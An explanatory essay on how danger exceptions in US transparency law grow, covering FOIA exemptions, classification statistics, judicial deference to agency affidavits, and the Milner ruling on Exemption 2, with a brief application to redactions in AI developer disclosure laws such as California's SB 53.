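# Danger exceptions in transparency laws: how they grow, and what that means for AI disclosure rules

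## What a danger exception is and how to tell whether it has grown

A transparency mandate is a law, rule or public commitment that requires a government body or company to disclose information. Some mandates work on request, as when a journalist asks an agency for a file, and others require publication on a schedule. Both let outsiders check the people whose decisions affect them. Voters can compare what an agency did with what it announced, and a factory's neighbors can find out what it stores.

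Nearly every transparency law contains a danger exception, a clause that permits withholding information because disclosing it could help someone cause harm. Laws need this exception because whoever publishes a document cannot choose its readers or take it back. An attacker would learn nothing useful from most documents. But one hostile reader could do serious damage with the name of an informant inside a gang, the weak points in a power station's defenses or the design of a nuclear weapon, while other readers lose fairly little if such details are withheld. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information, which appears in full in the White House's *21st Century Government*, states in its preamble that democratic principles require that the public know what its government does, and that national defense has always required some confidentiality.

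The clause also creates a temptation to misuse it, because the officials or companies that decide what is too dangerous to publish are often the ones publication would embarrass. Outsiders cannot easily test their judgment without seeing what they withheld. For these reasons, people suspect that danger exceptions tend to expand once enacted. American government records are a good place to start testing that suspicion, because federal agencies must report every year how often they withhold information and on what grounds.

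### The Freedom of Information Act

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) has given the public a right to request records from US federal agencies since 1967. As the statute stands in the U.S. Code, an agency must make records promptly available to "any person" who reasonably describes them and follows the agency's published procedure. That person need not be an American, although intelligence agencies may not answer requests from foreign governments. Release is the default. To withhold a record, an agency must normally fit it into one of nine exemptions:

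1. Information properly classified under an executive order, in the interest of national defense or foreign policy.
2. Matters related solely to an agency's internal personnel rules and practices.
3. Information that another federal statute exempts from disclosure.
4. Trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information.
5. Internal government memoranda that an agency could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit.
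6. Personnel, medical and similar files whose release would clearly invade someone's privacy without justification.
7. Law enforcement records, if release would cause one of six listed harms.
8. Regulators' reports on banks and other financial institutions.
9. Geological data about wells.

Only a few of these are danger exceptions. They include Exemption 1 and two of the six parts of Exemption 7. Part 7(E) protects investigative techniques and guidelines that could help people get around the law, and part 7(F) protects anyone's life or physical safety. Exemption 3 covers information that other statutes keep secret, so whether it guards against danger depends on the statute the agency cites.

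Since Congress amended the act in 2016, an agency may withhold an exempt record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. *Foreseeable Harm Standard*, a guide for requesters from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, describes the change as requiring a more specific inquiry into the harm that release would cause. In training slides from the American Society of Access Professionals (2024), the agency first asks whether the record, or a portion of it, falls within an exemption, and then whether it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm the interest behind that exemption. It must release the material unless both answers are yes. The slides also quote the Senate report on the amendment, which says that "speculative or abstract fears" and fear of embarrassment are not enough to justify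 withholding.

The agency must then go through the record passage by passage, because it has to release the harmless parts even when it withholds others. This duty is called segregability, and agencies usually meet it by redaction, which means removing passages from a document and releasing the rest. The agency must mark on the released copy how much it deleted and under which exemption, at the place of the deletion if technically feasible, unless the marking would itself cause the harm that the exemption is meant to prevent. A requester who thinks the agency cut too much can appeal within the agency and then sue. The judge decides the question afresh and may read the disputed records in private. The agency bears the burden of justifying its deletions, though judges often defer heavily to agencies about classified records, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*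 explains.

Agencies redact records far more often than they refuse requests outright. The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) counts 824,767 requests in fiscal year 2025 on which agencies weighed the exemptions. They released everything in 18.9 percent of these, part in 74.8 percent and nothing in 6.3 percent.

### Classified information

Exemption 1 lets agencies withhold national-security secrets that are properly classified under an executive order, a directive from the president to the government's agencies. Congress did not list the secrets itself. The current order is Executive Order 13526, which Obama issued in December 2009. It sets three levels of classification, based on the harm to national security that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally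 grave damage. An original classification decision is the first determination that a piece of information needs protection. Only the president, the vice president and officials with specific authority can make one, and the information must fall into one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence methods and weapons of mass destruction. A derivative decision applies an existing classification to a new document. An employee who summarizes a classified report or follows an agency's classification guide marks the new document to match, and needs no authority to classify.

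Few people make original classification decisions, while many make derivative ones. The *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from the Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives unit that supervises classification, lists 1,661 reported delegations of original authority for that year. Price (2017), in *National Archives*, gives the office's totals for fiscal year 2016 as 39,240 original decisions and 55,206,368 derivative ones, or about 1,400 derivative decisions for each original.

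The order also restricts classification. If officials have significant doubt about the need to classify something, they must leave it unclassified. They must set an expiry date for each secret, ordinarily within 25 years, and they may not classify anything to conceal lawbreaking or inefficiency or to avoid embarrassment.

### Frequency, scope and strength of reason

Expansion of an exception can mean three different things, which need not move together.

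Frequency is how often people use the exception, measured against how often they had the chance. Scope is the range of information it covers. A legislature can widen the scope openly by adding a category, and agencies or judges can widen it quietly by reading the existing wording more broadly. A president can widen FOIA's Exemption 1 without a vote in Congress, by issuing a new executive order that changes what agencies may withhold. Strength of reason is how likely, serious and specific the harm must be to justify withholding. An exception that once required evidence of probable harm and now requires only a plausible story has expanded, even if its wording and the number of uses have not changed.

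The 2016 amendment to FOIA favored openness by requiring agencies to give a stronger reason for using an exemption. It did not change the kinds of record the exemptions covered. Whether agencies then withheld records less often is a separate question.

Use of Exemption 3, by contrast, grew in both frequency and scope. *Freedom of Information Act*, a review by Congress's audit body, the Government Accountability Office, found that agencies' use of the exemption more than doubled between fiscal years 2012 and 2019. The number of requests they processed rose by only 32 percent, so uses per request rose by more than half. In the last three of those years, agencies also cited 19 statutes that they had not cited from 2010 to 2016. Congress had enacted or amended only four of them since 2016; the other 15 were older laws. This growth is weak evidence about danger exceptions in particular, because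 the statute that agencies cited most makes visa records confidential, and danger to the public is not the obvious reason for that.

### Why raw counts mislead

GAO's comparison is informative because it includes the number of requests as well as the number of uses. A count of uses alone is easier to find but much easier to misread. Suppose an agency has one danger exception and its workload doubles over ten years.

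| | Requests processed | Uses of the exception | Uses per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 5 |
| Year 10, version A | 2,000 | 100 | 5 |
| Year 10, version B | 2,000 | 150 | 7.5 |

In version A, officials behave as they did before, and the count has doubled because they receive twice as many requests. In version B, the rate has risen by half, but it may have risen only because the mix of requests changed. Suppose that in year 1 half the requests concerned police files, and that officials used the exception for 10% of those and for nothing else. If police files account for 1,500 of the 2,000 requests in year 10, officials with the same habits would use the exception 150 times.

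Agencies processed 769,903 FOIA requests in fiscal year 2015 and 1,635,055 in fiscal year 2025, so the number of times an exemption was cited would have more than doubled even if its rate of use had stayed constant. Government-wide figures also depend heavily on the Department of Homeland Security, which received 60 percent of all requests in 2025. That year Exemption 1, which covers classified records, made up 0.21 percent of all exemption citations and Exemption 7(E) made up 23.45 percent, while two privacy exemptions accounted for 61 percent. We can't tell much from Exemption 1's small share about how the military or the intelligence agencies treat the requests they receive.

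Counts of how often agencies use an exemption also don't measure how much they withhold. The Department of Justice's *Annual FOIA Report Preparation Handout* tells agencies to count each exemption once per request, so one blacked-out line counts the same as a thousand blacked-out pages. The counts also leave out delay. At the end of fiscal year 2025, agencies had 339,671 requests past the legal time limit, and none of them can count as a use of any exemption until an agency decides it.

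Figures on classification are even less reliable. Agencies reported 258,633 original decisions in 2005 and 53,425 in 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016), a research group that follows government secrecy. The 2016 total of 39,240 was the lowest on record. These numbers are estimates. The State Department's inspector general found that the department's survey had left out classified documents from the Secretary of State's own office, and the acting director of the oversight office replied that an actual count "is not feasible." The Federation of American Scientists (2017) added that a total counts momentous secrets and administrative details equally. It still thought the fall probably reflected a real reduction in secrecy, provided that the errors had stayed roughly constant. That seems a fair reading for original decisions, although derivative decisions rose by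 5 percent in 2016, when original ones fell by 27 percent. Later readers cannot follow the series much further because the oversight office's report for fiscal year 2018 had no figure for original decisions, according to *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019), a post on Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a nonprofit that seeks the release of government records.

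### Displacement

A fall in withholding under one exception can also hide a rise under another. Displacement happens when a court or legislature narrows one exception and an agency withholds records under a different one instead. Suppose an agency withholds 300 records a year under exception A and 100 under exception B. A court then narrows A, and the next year the agency withholds 50 records under A and 350 under B. Someone who counted only the records withheld under A would report a drop of five-sixths, but the total is still 400.

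FOIA makes displacement possible because agencies may invoke several exemptions at once. In *Poitras v. Department of Homeland Security*, a suit over a filmmaker's request, the FBI relied on Exemption 5 and three parts of Exemption 7, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemptions*. When several exemptions are claimed for the same passage, an agency can lose one claim and still withhold the passage. Annual totals may not show a rise in the other exemptions, since the agency was already citing them, so displacement is easier to see in individual records.

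### The claim and what would count against it

To say that danger exceptions tend to expand is to predict that, after adoption, people will use them at a higher rate, for more kinds of information, or for weaker reasons. An exception is evidence against this claim if somebody had a motive to stretch it over a long period, yet its rate of use stayed level, it covered no new kinds of information, the required reasons did not weaken, and no neighboring exception grew instead. An exception that grew and then shrank is also evidence against the claim, at least against the version in which growth is one-way.

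An exception can expand without being abused. If attacks on chemical plants became common, withholding more plant records might be the right response, so each case requires checking whether the danger grew along with the exception. Famous examples also make expansion look more common than it is, because the best-known exceptions are the ones that ended in lawsuits or scandals. An exception that stayed small for forty years attracts few articles.

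Laws such as California's SB 53 now require developers of the most capable AI models to publish documents about how they manage the risks, but allow them to redact those documents. The danger exception in these laws is the misuse exception, which covers information that would help people misuse a model or attack its developer. For example, a full account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon could serve as instructions for someone else. But the redactions are often self-judged, meaning that the developer needs nobody else's prior approval, and a missing passage could just as well be one that showed how limited the testing was. It is hard to write an exception that keeps dangerous instructions from being published without also letting developers or governments withhold whatever they like.

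## The national-security exemption in the US Freedom of Information Act

In 1966, Congress exempted matters "specifically required by Executive order to be kept secret" for the sake of national defense or foreign policy. This provision, Exemption 1, let the president define the secrets. Congress also told judges to decide disputes afresh, without deferring to the agency, which was hard to reconcile with the exemption. Courts and Congress have argued ever since about how far a judge may second-guess an official who says that releasing a record would be dangerous.

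### How judges came to defer

In *Defense and Deference*, Perlin (2020) traces this argument and measures how closely judges now examine agencies' claims. The first judges to face the question deferred to agencies. When a historian sued the Army for a file on the forced return of displaced Soviet citizens, a trial court held in 1969 that it would overturn only classifications that were "clearly arbitrary and unsupportable." The Supreme Court went further in *EPA v. Mink* (1973), in which members of Congress sought a report on nuclear testing in Alaska. The justices ruled that an agency needed only an affidavit (a sworn written statement) that officials had classified the record under the executive order. Judges could not ask whether the classification was correct, or read the record in private to check.

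Congress overturned that ruling in 1974, after Watergate. President Ford vetoed the bill as an unconstitutional intrusion on his powers and proposed that judges uphold any classification that had a "reasonable basis," but Congress overrode the veto. Since then, Exemption 1 has protected a record only if it is "in fact properly classified," and judges could read classified records in private to decide. However, the committee that settled the bill's final text wrote in its report that judges should give "substantial weight" to an agency's affidavit. Some scholars think the committee added the phrase to placate Ford.

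In *Ray v. Turner* (1978), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, tried to combine fresh review with substantial weight for the agency's affidavit. Two people had asked the CIA for its files on them, and a trial judge had dismissed their suit based on a CIA official's affidavit. The appeals court sent the case back. The official had claimed three exemptions for a three-page memorandum without matching any of them to a passage, so nobody could tell whether the CIA could safely release part of it. The court held that a judge must first give the affidavit substantial weight, but that the burden of proof stays with the government. A judge who still felt uneasy could read the records even without any sign that officials had lied, and could take into account their "inherent tendency to resist disclosure."

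In later cases judges relied more and more on the affidavit alone. The same court held in *Halperin v. CIA* (1980) that a judge should not inquire in detail into whether the agency was right, and by 2009 it was accepting any justification that appeared "logical" or "plausible." Schulhofer concludes in *Access to National Security Information* that most courts now apply, in effect, the "reasonable basis" test that Congress rejected in 1974. Under a 1987 version of the test, a requester can get past a logical affidavit only with contrary evidence or signs of bad faith, which someone who has never seen the record will rarely have.

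Sources disagree about how strict judges ever were. Schulhofer finds that judges often read classified records in the decade after the amendments. The Department of Justice says they routinely accepted affidavits from the start, until the D.C. Circuit partly changed course in 1978. If the department is right, strict review lasted only a short time.

### Indexes, mosaics and refusals to confirm

A judge who does not read the records depends on the agency's description of them. Before 1973, that description was often a single affidavit covering many documents, which gave the requester nothing specific to dispute. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the D.C. Circuit required agencies to list each withheld record or passage with the reason for withholding it, a list now called a Vaughn index. For example, an entry might cite Exemption 1 for the third paragraph of a cable because it names an informant.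 The requester can then challenge that entry, and the judge can ask to see that paragraph instead of the whole file.

The index helps only if its descriptions are informative. In 1981 the *Washington Post* asked the Defense Department for records of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, and the dispute grew to cover 2,000 documents and 14,000 pages. Seven years into the lawsuit, a court-appointed examiner reviewed a sample and questioned some of the deletions. The department looked again and released numerous documents, including an Associated Press news report. It had not disclosed in its affidavits or index that it was withholding a published news story. Perlin also cites the legal scholar Margaret Kwoka's complaint that judges treat the index as a reason to deny requesters discovery, the usual right to demand evidence from the other side.

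Agencies can also give the judge an affidavit that the requester may not see. The D.C. Circuit approved this practice in *Hayden v. National Security Agency/Central Security Service*, accepting "some sacrifice to the pure adversary process" in a limited range of security cases. The judge learns more this way but hears no one argue the other side. Such an affidavit can decide a case. In one case that the Department of Justice lists among its early defeats, a trial judge ordered disclosure because senior officials had already publicly acknowledged a covert action. An appeals court told the judge to consider the State Department's classified affidavit, and the judge then ruled against disclosure.

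The mosaic argument is that harmless items must be withheld because an adversary could combine them into something harmful. This makes an agency's prediction of harm much harder to test. A judge can normally ask what damage a particular fact would do, but under the mosaic argument the answer depends on what else an adversary knows, which the judge has no way to find out. The plaintiffs in *Halperin* wanted to know how much the CIA had paid in legal fees. The court saw no apparent danger in the figures themselves, but accepted that, like a piece of a jigsaw puzzle, they might help someone identify a covert transaction.

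Some mosaic claims must be correct, since analysts do piece secrets together from scraps. But the argument has no natural limit. In *Bassiouni v. CIA* (2004), another appeals court let the CIA withhold even information it had collected from public sources, because an official choosing which items to release might miss a clue that a foreign service would catch. Schulhofer objects that nobody can prove such a claim false. A federal court in California, however, rejected the argument in 2005.

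A judge has even less to review when an agency gives a Glomar response, refusing to say whether records exist on the grounds that a yes or no would itself reveal a secret. The name comes from the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA financed to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When a reporter asked for records about the project, the CIA would neither confirm nor deny having any. With no index or passages to read, the judge can assess only the agency's reason for refusing to answer. In 2005 a New York judge upheld one such response from the CIA despite a "concern" that the agency was less interested in protecting intelligence work than in hiding possible violations of law.

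### Testing how closely judges look

Agencies nearly always win these cases, but they may nearly always be right, so their win rate alone does not show that judges are lax. Perlin therefore looked at the quality of the reasons the agencies gave. She used a legal database to list the federal decisions that cited Exemption 1 after Obama issued his classification order in December 2009. She took every case from outside the D.C. Circuit and a random sample from inside it, then dropped those in which the court had not ruled on the exemption. She counted each ruling separately when a court ruled on different sets of records or ruled several times in one lawsuit, which gave her 106 rulings.

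Perlin scored the government's declarations, meaning its affidavits and any Vaughn index she could find, from 0 to 3. A declaration scored low if it only repeated the executive order's wording, for example by stating that a record "contained intelligence sources and methods." It scored high if it named a concrete harm and explained how release would cause it, for example by stating that a document discussed moving a captured fighter into an unnamed ally's custody and that release would endanger the prisoner, the transfer and relations with that country. She scored each declaration without looking at the outcome and chose the higher score when in doubt. Ten Yale students who did not know the study's purpose scored a random set, and their average matched her score on every declaration in it.

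| Score | Rulings | Upheld the withholding | Asked for more or put off a decision | Ruled against the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clearly inadequate) | 21 | 16 (76.2%) | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 26 | 18 (69.2%) | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 15 (83.3%) | 3 | 0 |
| 3 (clearly adequate) | 41 | 35 (85.4%) | 4 | 2 |

Agencies won 76.2 percent of the time with declarations that did not meet the courts' own lenient standard. Perlin then ran two regressions, which are statistical models, to test how well the score predicted the result. The first used the score alone, and the second controlled for whether the agency had also filed a secret declaration, how highly it had classified the records, whether the judge had read them, and the share of judges appointed by Republican presidents. Neither the score nor any of these factors made a statistically significant difference.

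The second result is weaker than it sounds. Reliably detecting a gap of nine percentage points would take about 280 declarations of each kind, and Perlin had 21 of the worst and 41 of the best, so better declarations may well help somewhat. She did the main scoring herself, and she gave the highest score she could where an agency had filed a secret declaration, so the top group may include some poor ones. Washington is also underrepresented. Only 22 of the rulings came from the D.C. Circuit, while nearly half of all FOIA suits filed in 2014 were brought in Washington, according to The National Law Journal's *D.C. Federal Judges Play Outsized Role Nationally in FOIA Actions*. The Washington rulings she had show no sign of stricter review, since judges there upheld four of five withholdings that rested on the worst declarations. Perlin acknowledges that a badly explained secret can still be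 a real one, so her 16 cases show that judges accepted weak reasons, but not whether the records were dangerous.

Mart and Ginsburg (2014), in *[Dis-]Informing the People's Discretion*, studied the D.C. Circuit in much more depth but looked at outcomes rather than the quality of declarations. Requesters won fully or partly in 6 of 163 trial-court decisions (3.7 percent) between 1974 and 2012. The parties' characteristics were the best predictor of disclosure, and D.C. Circuit panels with a Republican majority never ordered it. Perlin's figures are similar, with the government losing outright in 5 of 106 rulings.

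National security explains only part of judges' deference to agencies in FOIA cases. An earlier study by the law professor Paul Verkuil, which Perlin summarizes, found that courts upheld agencies in 90 percent of all FOIA cases. Verkuil had expected 40 to 50 percent from courts reviewing agency decisions afresh. Without the Exemption 1 cases, the figure was still 89 percent, so judges also defer heavily on privacy and trade secrets.

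Court rulings also leave out the records that agencies release to avoid a ruling. Schulhofer points out that a lawsuit often prompts an agency to review its own classifications and settle, and that requests and lawsuits about the abuse of detainees overseas led to the release of more than 100,000 pages of classified material. His most striking example of a court victory is a 2008 appeals court order to release photographs of detainee abuse, but the Supreme Court vacated that decision the next year.

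### Whether judges should defer

One argument for deference is that the Constitution may not let Congress give judges the last word on classification. The Supreme Court wrote in 1988 that the president's authority to classify information comes primarily from the Constitution and does not depend on Congress. Perlin replies that a president's power is weakest where Congress has legislated against his wishes, as it did in 1974. She adds, and this seems right, that judges are only checking whether officials followed the president's own order.

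The argument from expertise is harder to answer. An intelligence officer knows which foreign services are watching and what they have already learned, while a judge sees one lawsuit. An agency can also correct a mistaken refusal later, but not a mistaken release. Perlin and Schulhofer both answer that officials have their own motives for secrecy and, by most accounts, classify too much. Schulhofer also argues that whether to release a record depends partly on its value to the public, which intelligence officers have no special skill in judging. He knows of no harm to national security from FOIA disclosures, but he concedes that judges have used their powers sparingly, so the lack of known harm cannot show what would happen if they used them more.

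Judges could be stricter without overruling officials' predictions of harm. They can ask the agency for a better explanation, in private if necessary. This takes the agency some work but makes nothing public. Appeals courts have occasionally done this, as when the Ninth Circuit rejected the FBI's "boilerplate" in 1991. Yet in Perlin's sample, judges who received the worst declarations asked for more or put off a decision in only 3 of 21 rulings. Expertise is a good reason to trust an official's reasoned prediction, but these declarations gave hardly any reasoning.

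Perlin proposes that agencies state how probable the harm is as well as how serious. An official who had to write down that the chance of harm was one in a thousand might reconsider withholding the record. But the agency would supply the estimate, and a judge who cannot test the agency's explanation could not easily test its estimate either.

### How often agencies use the exemption

Agencies' annual reports do not show growing use of Exemption 1, although one would expect growth if weak reasons are usually enough. This is true even after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when agencies had strong motives to stretch the exemption. In March 2002 the White House chief of staff told agencies to withhold information for national-security reasons even where Exemption 1 did not apply. Yet LaFleur (2003), in *Privacy tops reasons agencies withhold information*, examined the reports of 25 agencies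 and found that most, including the Defense Department but not the State Department, used the exemption less often in 2002. LaFleur warns that agencies reported their figures inconsistently.

A comparison of 22 agencies in 2000 and 2004 by the Coalition of Journalists for Open Government, reported in The News Media & The Law's *Exemptions rule* (2006), supports the same conclusion. Total use of exemptions rose 22 percent, while use of Exemption 1 fell 26 percent. Agencies processed 13 percent fewer requests in 2004, so use per request rose about 40 percent overall and fell about 15 percent for Exemption 1. The coalition's coordinator, Pete Weitzel, suggested that requesters were asking for less sensitive material in wartime. If so, officials may have been just as ready to use the exemption but had fewer occasions to.

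More recent figures come from the Department of Justice's *Summary of Annual FOIA Reports for Fiscal Year 2018* and its equivalent for 2025.

| | Fiscal 2018 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests on which agencies weighed the exemptions | 581,416 | 824,767 |
| Share of these released in full | 38.3% | 18.9% |
| Exemption 1 as a share of all exemption citations | 0.49% | 0.21% |

The department's chart shows the 0.49 percent as a share of exemption citations, not of requests as Perlin describes it. That share can fall because agencies cite other exemptions more. Agencies withheld something from about 669,000 requests in 2025, up from 358,000 in 2018. If they cited the same number of exemptions for each of those requests in both years, they used Exemption 1 about a fifth fewer times in 2025. This estimate is rough, but use of Exemption 1 could have grown only if total exemption citations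 grew much faster than the number of those requests. The mix of records also changed, as the Department of Homeland Security's share of incoming requests grew by 14 percentage points.

Exemption 1 therefore expanded mainly by letting agencies withhold records for weaker reasons. In 1974 Congress demanded proof that a record was properly classified, but judges came to accept a plausible statement that it was, sometimes with hardly any explanation. The exemption's scope also grew, as agencies used the mosaic argument to withhold facts that were harmless on their own and the Glomar response to avoid confirming or denying that records existed. Agencies did not use the exemption more often in the years for which there are figures. The growth was also not all in one direction, because agencies must still explain more today than they had to under *Mink*.

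Some withholding may also have shifted from Exemption 1 to other exemptions. In another case on the Department of Justice's list, a judge rejected the FBI's classification of certain records but withheld the information anyway under a privacy exemption. Between 2000 and 2004, use of Exemption 1 fell by a quarter, while the same 22 agencies tripled their use of Exemption 2, which was written for internal personnel rules.

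## A security exemption struck down in 2011 and the statutes that replaced it

Exemption 2 covers matters "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency." Congress chose that wording in 1966 to replace an older exemption for "internal management," which agencies had used to withhold masses of documents. The Senate committee's examples of such matters were parking, lunch hours and sick leave. Few people would ask for records like these, and the exemption mainly spared agencies the trouble of collecting them. By 2009, however, agencies were citing it more than 70,000 times a year, and the records they withheld included surveillance manuals, building plans and maps of stored explosives. The Supreme Court ended that use of the exemption in March 2011. Because it ended on a known date, it is a good case for studying displacement.

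### How a personnel rule came to cover security

In 1976 the Supreme Court refused to let the Air Force Academy use Exemption 2 to withhold summaries of honor-code hearings. The justices read the exemption narrowly but left open whether it might also cover records whose release could help people get around an agency's rules.

Two years later Michael Crooker asked the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms for a manual that taught new agents how to watch people, vehicles and buildings. The bureau refused, then released the manual on administrative appeal, except for portions of pages 8 to 29, which it said would help people break the law without being caught. Crooker sued without a lawyer. He argued that citizens have an interest in how federal agents spy on them, but he did not dispute the bureau's prediction. The trial judge read the manual and ruled for the bureau. In 1980 three judges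 of the D.C. Circuit ruled for Crooker, applying the court's 1978 holding that "personnel rules and practices" meant pay, pensions, vacations, parking and the like. The full court then threw out their decision and heard the case again.

In *Crooker v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco & Firearms* (1981), the full D.C. Circuit ruled for the bureau and set a two-part test. An agency could withhold a record if it was predominantly internal and its release would significantly risk circumvention of the law or agency regulations. The judges read the exemption's word "solely" as "predominantly" because almost nothing an agency does is purely internal. They took the idea of circumvention partly from the House committee's report, which said the exemption would protect manuals for investigators and examiners. The Senate's report mentioned only lunch hours and similar trivia, but the judges did not think it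 contradicted the House report on manuals. They also doubted that Congress would have passed a disclosure law that frustrated law enforcement.

Lawyers came to call the trivial personnel matters "Low 2" and the new security category "High 2." A surveillance manual is an easy case for a danger exception, but judges also applied the test outside policing, and even where there was no physical danger. In his Supreme Court dissent in *Milner v. Department of Navy* (2011), Justice Stephen Breyer defended High 2 and listed records that judges had let agencies withhold under it. Some would plainly help an attacker, such as blueprints of buildings that store biological agents and documents that would help hackers get into NASA's computers. Others concerned money or bargaining, such as a financial regulator's guidelines for settling cases and the rules for processing Medicare claims. The Forest Service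 also tried to withhold the nesting sites of birds under Exemption 2, but two appeals courts ordered it to disclose them.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the White House chief of staff encouraged agencies in a 2002 memorandum to withhold sensitive records under Exemption 2, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Between 1998 and 2006, use of the exemption rose 344 percent, while use of all exemptions rose 83 percent. The Supreme Court took these figures from a brief by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that supported the requester. Exemption 2's share of all citations was therefore about 2.4 times as large in 2006 as in 1998, so a growing workload cannot explain the whole rise. The figures combine High 2 and Low 2, however, and part of the growth may have come from trivial material, because agencies had also stretched Low 2 to cover case-file numbers and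 routing slips.

### The ruling in *Milner*

Glen Milner, an activist who lived near Puget Sound in Washington State, wanted to know whether an explosion at the naval base on Indian Island would endanger people nearby. The Navy stores weapons and ammunition there. It calculates how far apart to keep explosives so that one blast does not set off another, and it maps the effects of hypothetical explosions. Milner asked for the data and maps in 2003 and 2004. The Navy refused, citing High 2. The appeals court for the western states agreed, because the maps would show a terrorist which targets to hit for the most damage.

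The same details in such a map can help an attacker choose a target and help neighbors judge whether they are in danger, so redaction cannot easily separate the two uses. Not all officials judged the risk the same way. According to HeraldNet's *High court rules against government in open records case*, an official at a nearby submarine base gave Milner a map of the probable damage from an explosion there.

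The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Milner. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion relied on the ordinary meaning of the word "personnel," which covers hiring, pay, discipline and other conditions of employment. The Navy's data concerned "the physical rules governing explosives, not the workplace rules governing sailors." Kagan also noted that Congress had amended Exemption 7(E) in 1986 to include the circumvention test from *Crooker*, but only for law enforcement records. That amendment would have achieved nothing if Exemption 2 already protected every internal record that might help someone evade the law.

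As a fallback, the government argued that "personnel rules" could mean any rules for personnel to follow. Kagan replied that agencies act only through their personnel, so this reading would cover nearly all their internal rules. An agency that could not meet the conditions of another exemption would then cite Exemption 2 instead.

Kagan wrote that the Court had no reason to doubt the Navy's account of the danger of releasing the maps, but that Congress had not enacted the exemption the government wanted. Breyer answered that High 2 had worked for thirty years and that judges had rejected unreasonable claims. He asked what would now protect building plans, computer passwords and safe combinations, which nobody compiles for law enforcement. Classifying building plans, he wrote, would take time and make it harder to share them with fire departments, and both Congress and the president thought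 the government already classified too much.

Breyer was right that the ruling left a gap, since no sensible law would force an agency to publish its passwords. But the *Crooker* test, which courts had used to fill that gap, was broad enough to cover Medicare guidelines. Kagan's solution was slower, but it would require Congress to name each new kind of secret in a public law.

### Where the withholding went

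Kagan listed several other ways to protect the maps. The Navy could classify them, even after a request, and withhold them under Exemption 1. It could argue under Exemption 7(F) that releasing them would endanger someone's life or safety. Or the government could ask Congress for a new law.

Exemption 7 applies only to records "compiled for law enforcement purposes." Justice Samuel Alito argued for reading this phrase broadly, in a concurring opinion that no other justice joined. In his view, law enforcement includes preventing crime and keeping places secure, it need not be a record's only purpose, and an agency can compile an existing record for that purpose later. Under this reading, an architect's drawings of a federal building could qualify once officials had given them to law enforcement officers for security purposes.

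Alito's opinion was not binding, but the Department of Justice's *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Milner* recommended his approach to every agency. It listed exemptions that might cover former High 2 records. Exemption 7(E) could protect security techniques, and 7(F) could protect records such as maps of the land that would flood if a dam broke, which a Utah court had let an agency withhold in 2003. Exemption 4, for confidential business information, might cover a power company's plans for a nuclear plant, and Exemption 6, for personal privacy, might cover the passcodes for a conference call. The department also suggested that agencies with a recurring problem ask Congress for a new secrecy statute. It urged agencies to release routine records whose disclosure would do no foreseeable harm, and it conceded that some sensitive records would fit no exemption.

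Milner's own case followed this sequence. Back in the trial court, the Navy argued that the maps were exempt under 7(F). Before the judge ruled, Congress passed a defense bill in December 2011 that added section 130e to Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which deals with the armed forces. The section allows the Defense Department to withhold "critical infrastructure security information," meaning unclassified details that would reveal a weakness whose exploitation could seriously disrupt or damage the department's operations, property or facilities. PolicyRisk's summary of the section lists explosives safety, hazardous chemicals and pipelines among the examples. The trial judge indicated that the Navy would probably win under the new law, and Milner settled. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Government adapts to loss of “High 2” exemption* reports that the Navy paid more than $75,000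 of his legal fees and released about 20 pages of other documents, but never released the maps.

Less than ten months after Milner's victory, Congress gave the Defense Department a new exemption that covered his maps, but it is harder to use than High 2 was. The U.S. Code's *Treatment under Freedom of Information Act of certain critical infrastructure security information* requires the department to determine in writing that the information fits the definition and that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the case for withholding, and to make its reasons available to the public. Under its own guidelines, the department also asks the requester to explain why the public would benefit. In Milner's case, a senior official wrote in June 2012 that the neighbors' interest was legitimate but that the likely harm was much more significant. Milner thought the new law was "a little more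 liberal" than High 2 because the Navy had begun to release more in response to another of his requests. A document he received in the settlement described how the Navy would tow a burning ship away from shore and sink it before it could explode.

The Department of Defense (2018) later asked Congress to widen the section to cover unclassified military tactics, techniques, procedures and rules of engagement whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to give an adversary an operational advantage. As of August 2026, the section still covered only critical infrastructure. Because the exemption listed specific topics, the department had to ask Congress openly to add to them. Under *Crooker*, it could have made the same argument to a judge, one record at a time.

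The fate of the other High 2 records is much less clear. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press counted 79,544 agency citations of Exemption 2 in fiscal year 2009 and 24,440 in fiscal year 2011, a fall of 69 percent. Some of this fall may have come before the ruling, since the comparison starts two years earlier. But High 2 was still available for five months of fiscal year 2011, so the full effect was probably larger. By 2025 Exemption 2 made up only 0.11 percent of all exemption citations.

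Agencies cited Exemption 2 about 55,000 fewer times in 2011 than in 2009, and the new defense statute, Section 130e, can't account for much of that drop. It is not among the fifteen statutes that agencies used most under Exemption 3 between 2010 and 2019, and the fifteenth was used 7,474 times in the whole decade. The Defense Department was also not the main user of Exemption 2. It cited the exemption 3,364 times in 2010, according to Unredacted (2011).

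Agencies more likely shifted their claims to Exemption 7(E), which has the same circumvention test and accounted for nearly a quarter of exemption citations in 2025. That figure alone is weak evidence of a shift, because the Department of Homeland Security handles most federal requests and its law enforcement files would produce many 7(E) citations even without *Milner*. Measuring the rise in 7(E) citations after 2011 would also miss some of the shift, because agencies had often cited Exemptions 2 and 7(E) for the same passage, as the FBI did for records about the security of the Supreme Court building. When Exemption 2 no longer applied, such a passage stayed secret under 7(E) without adding to the count.

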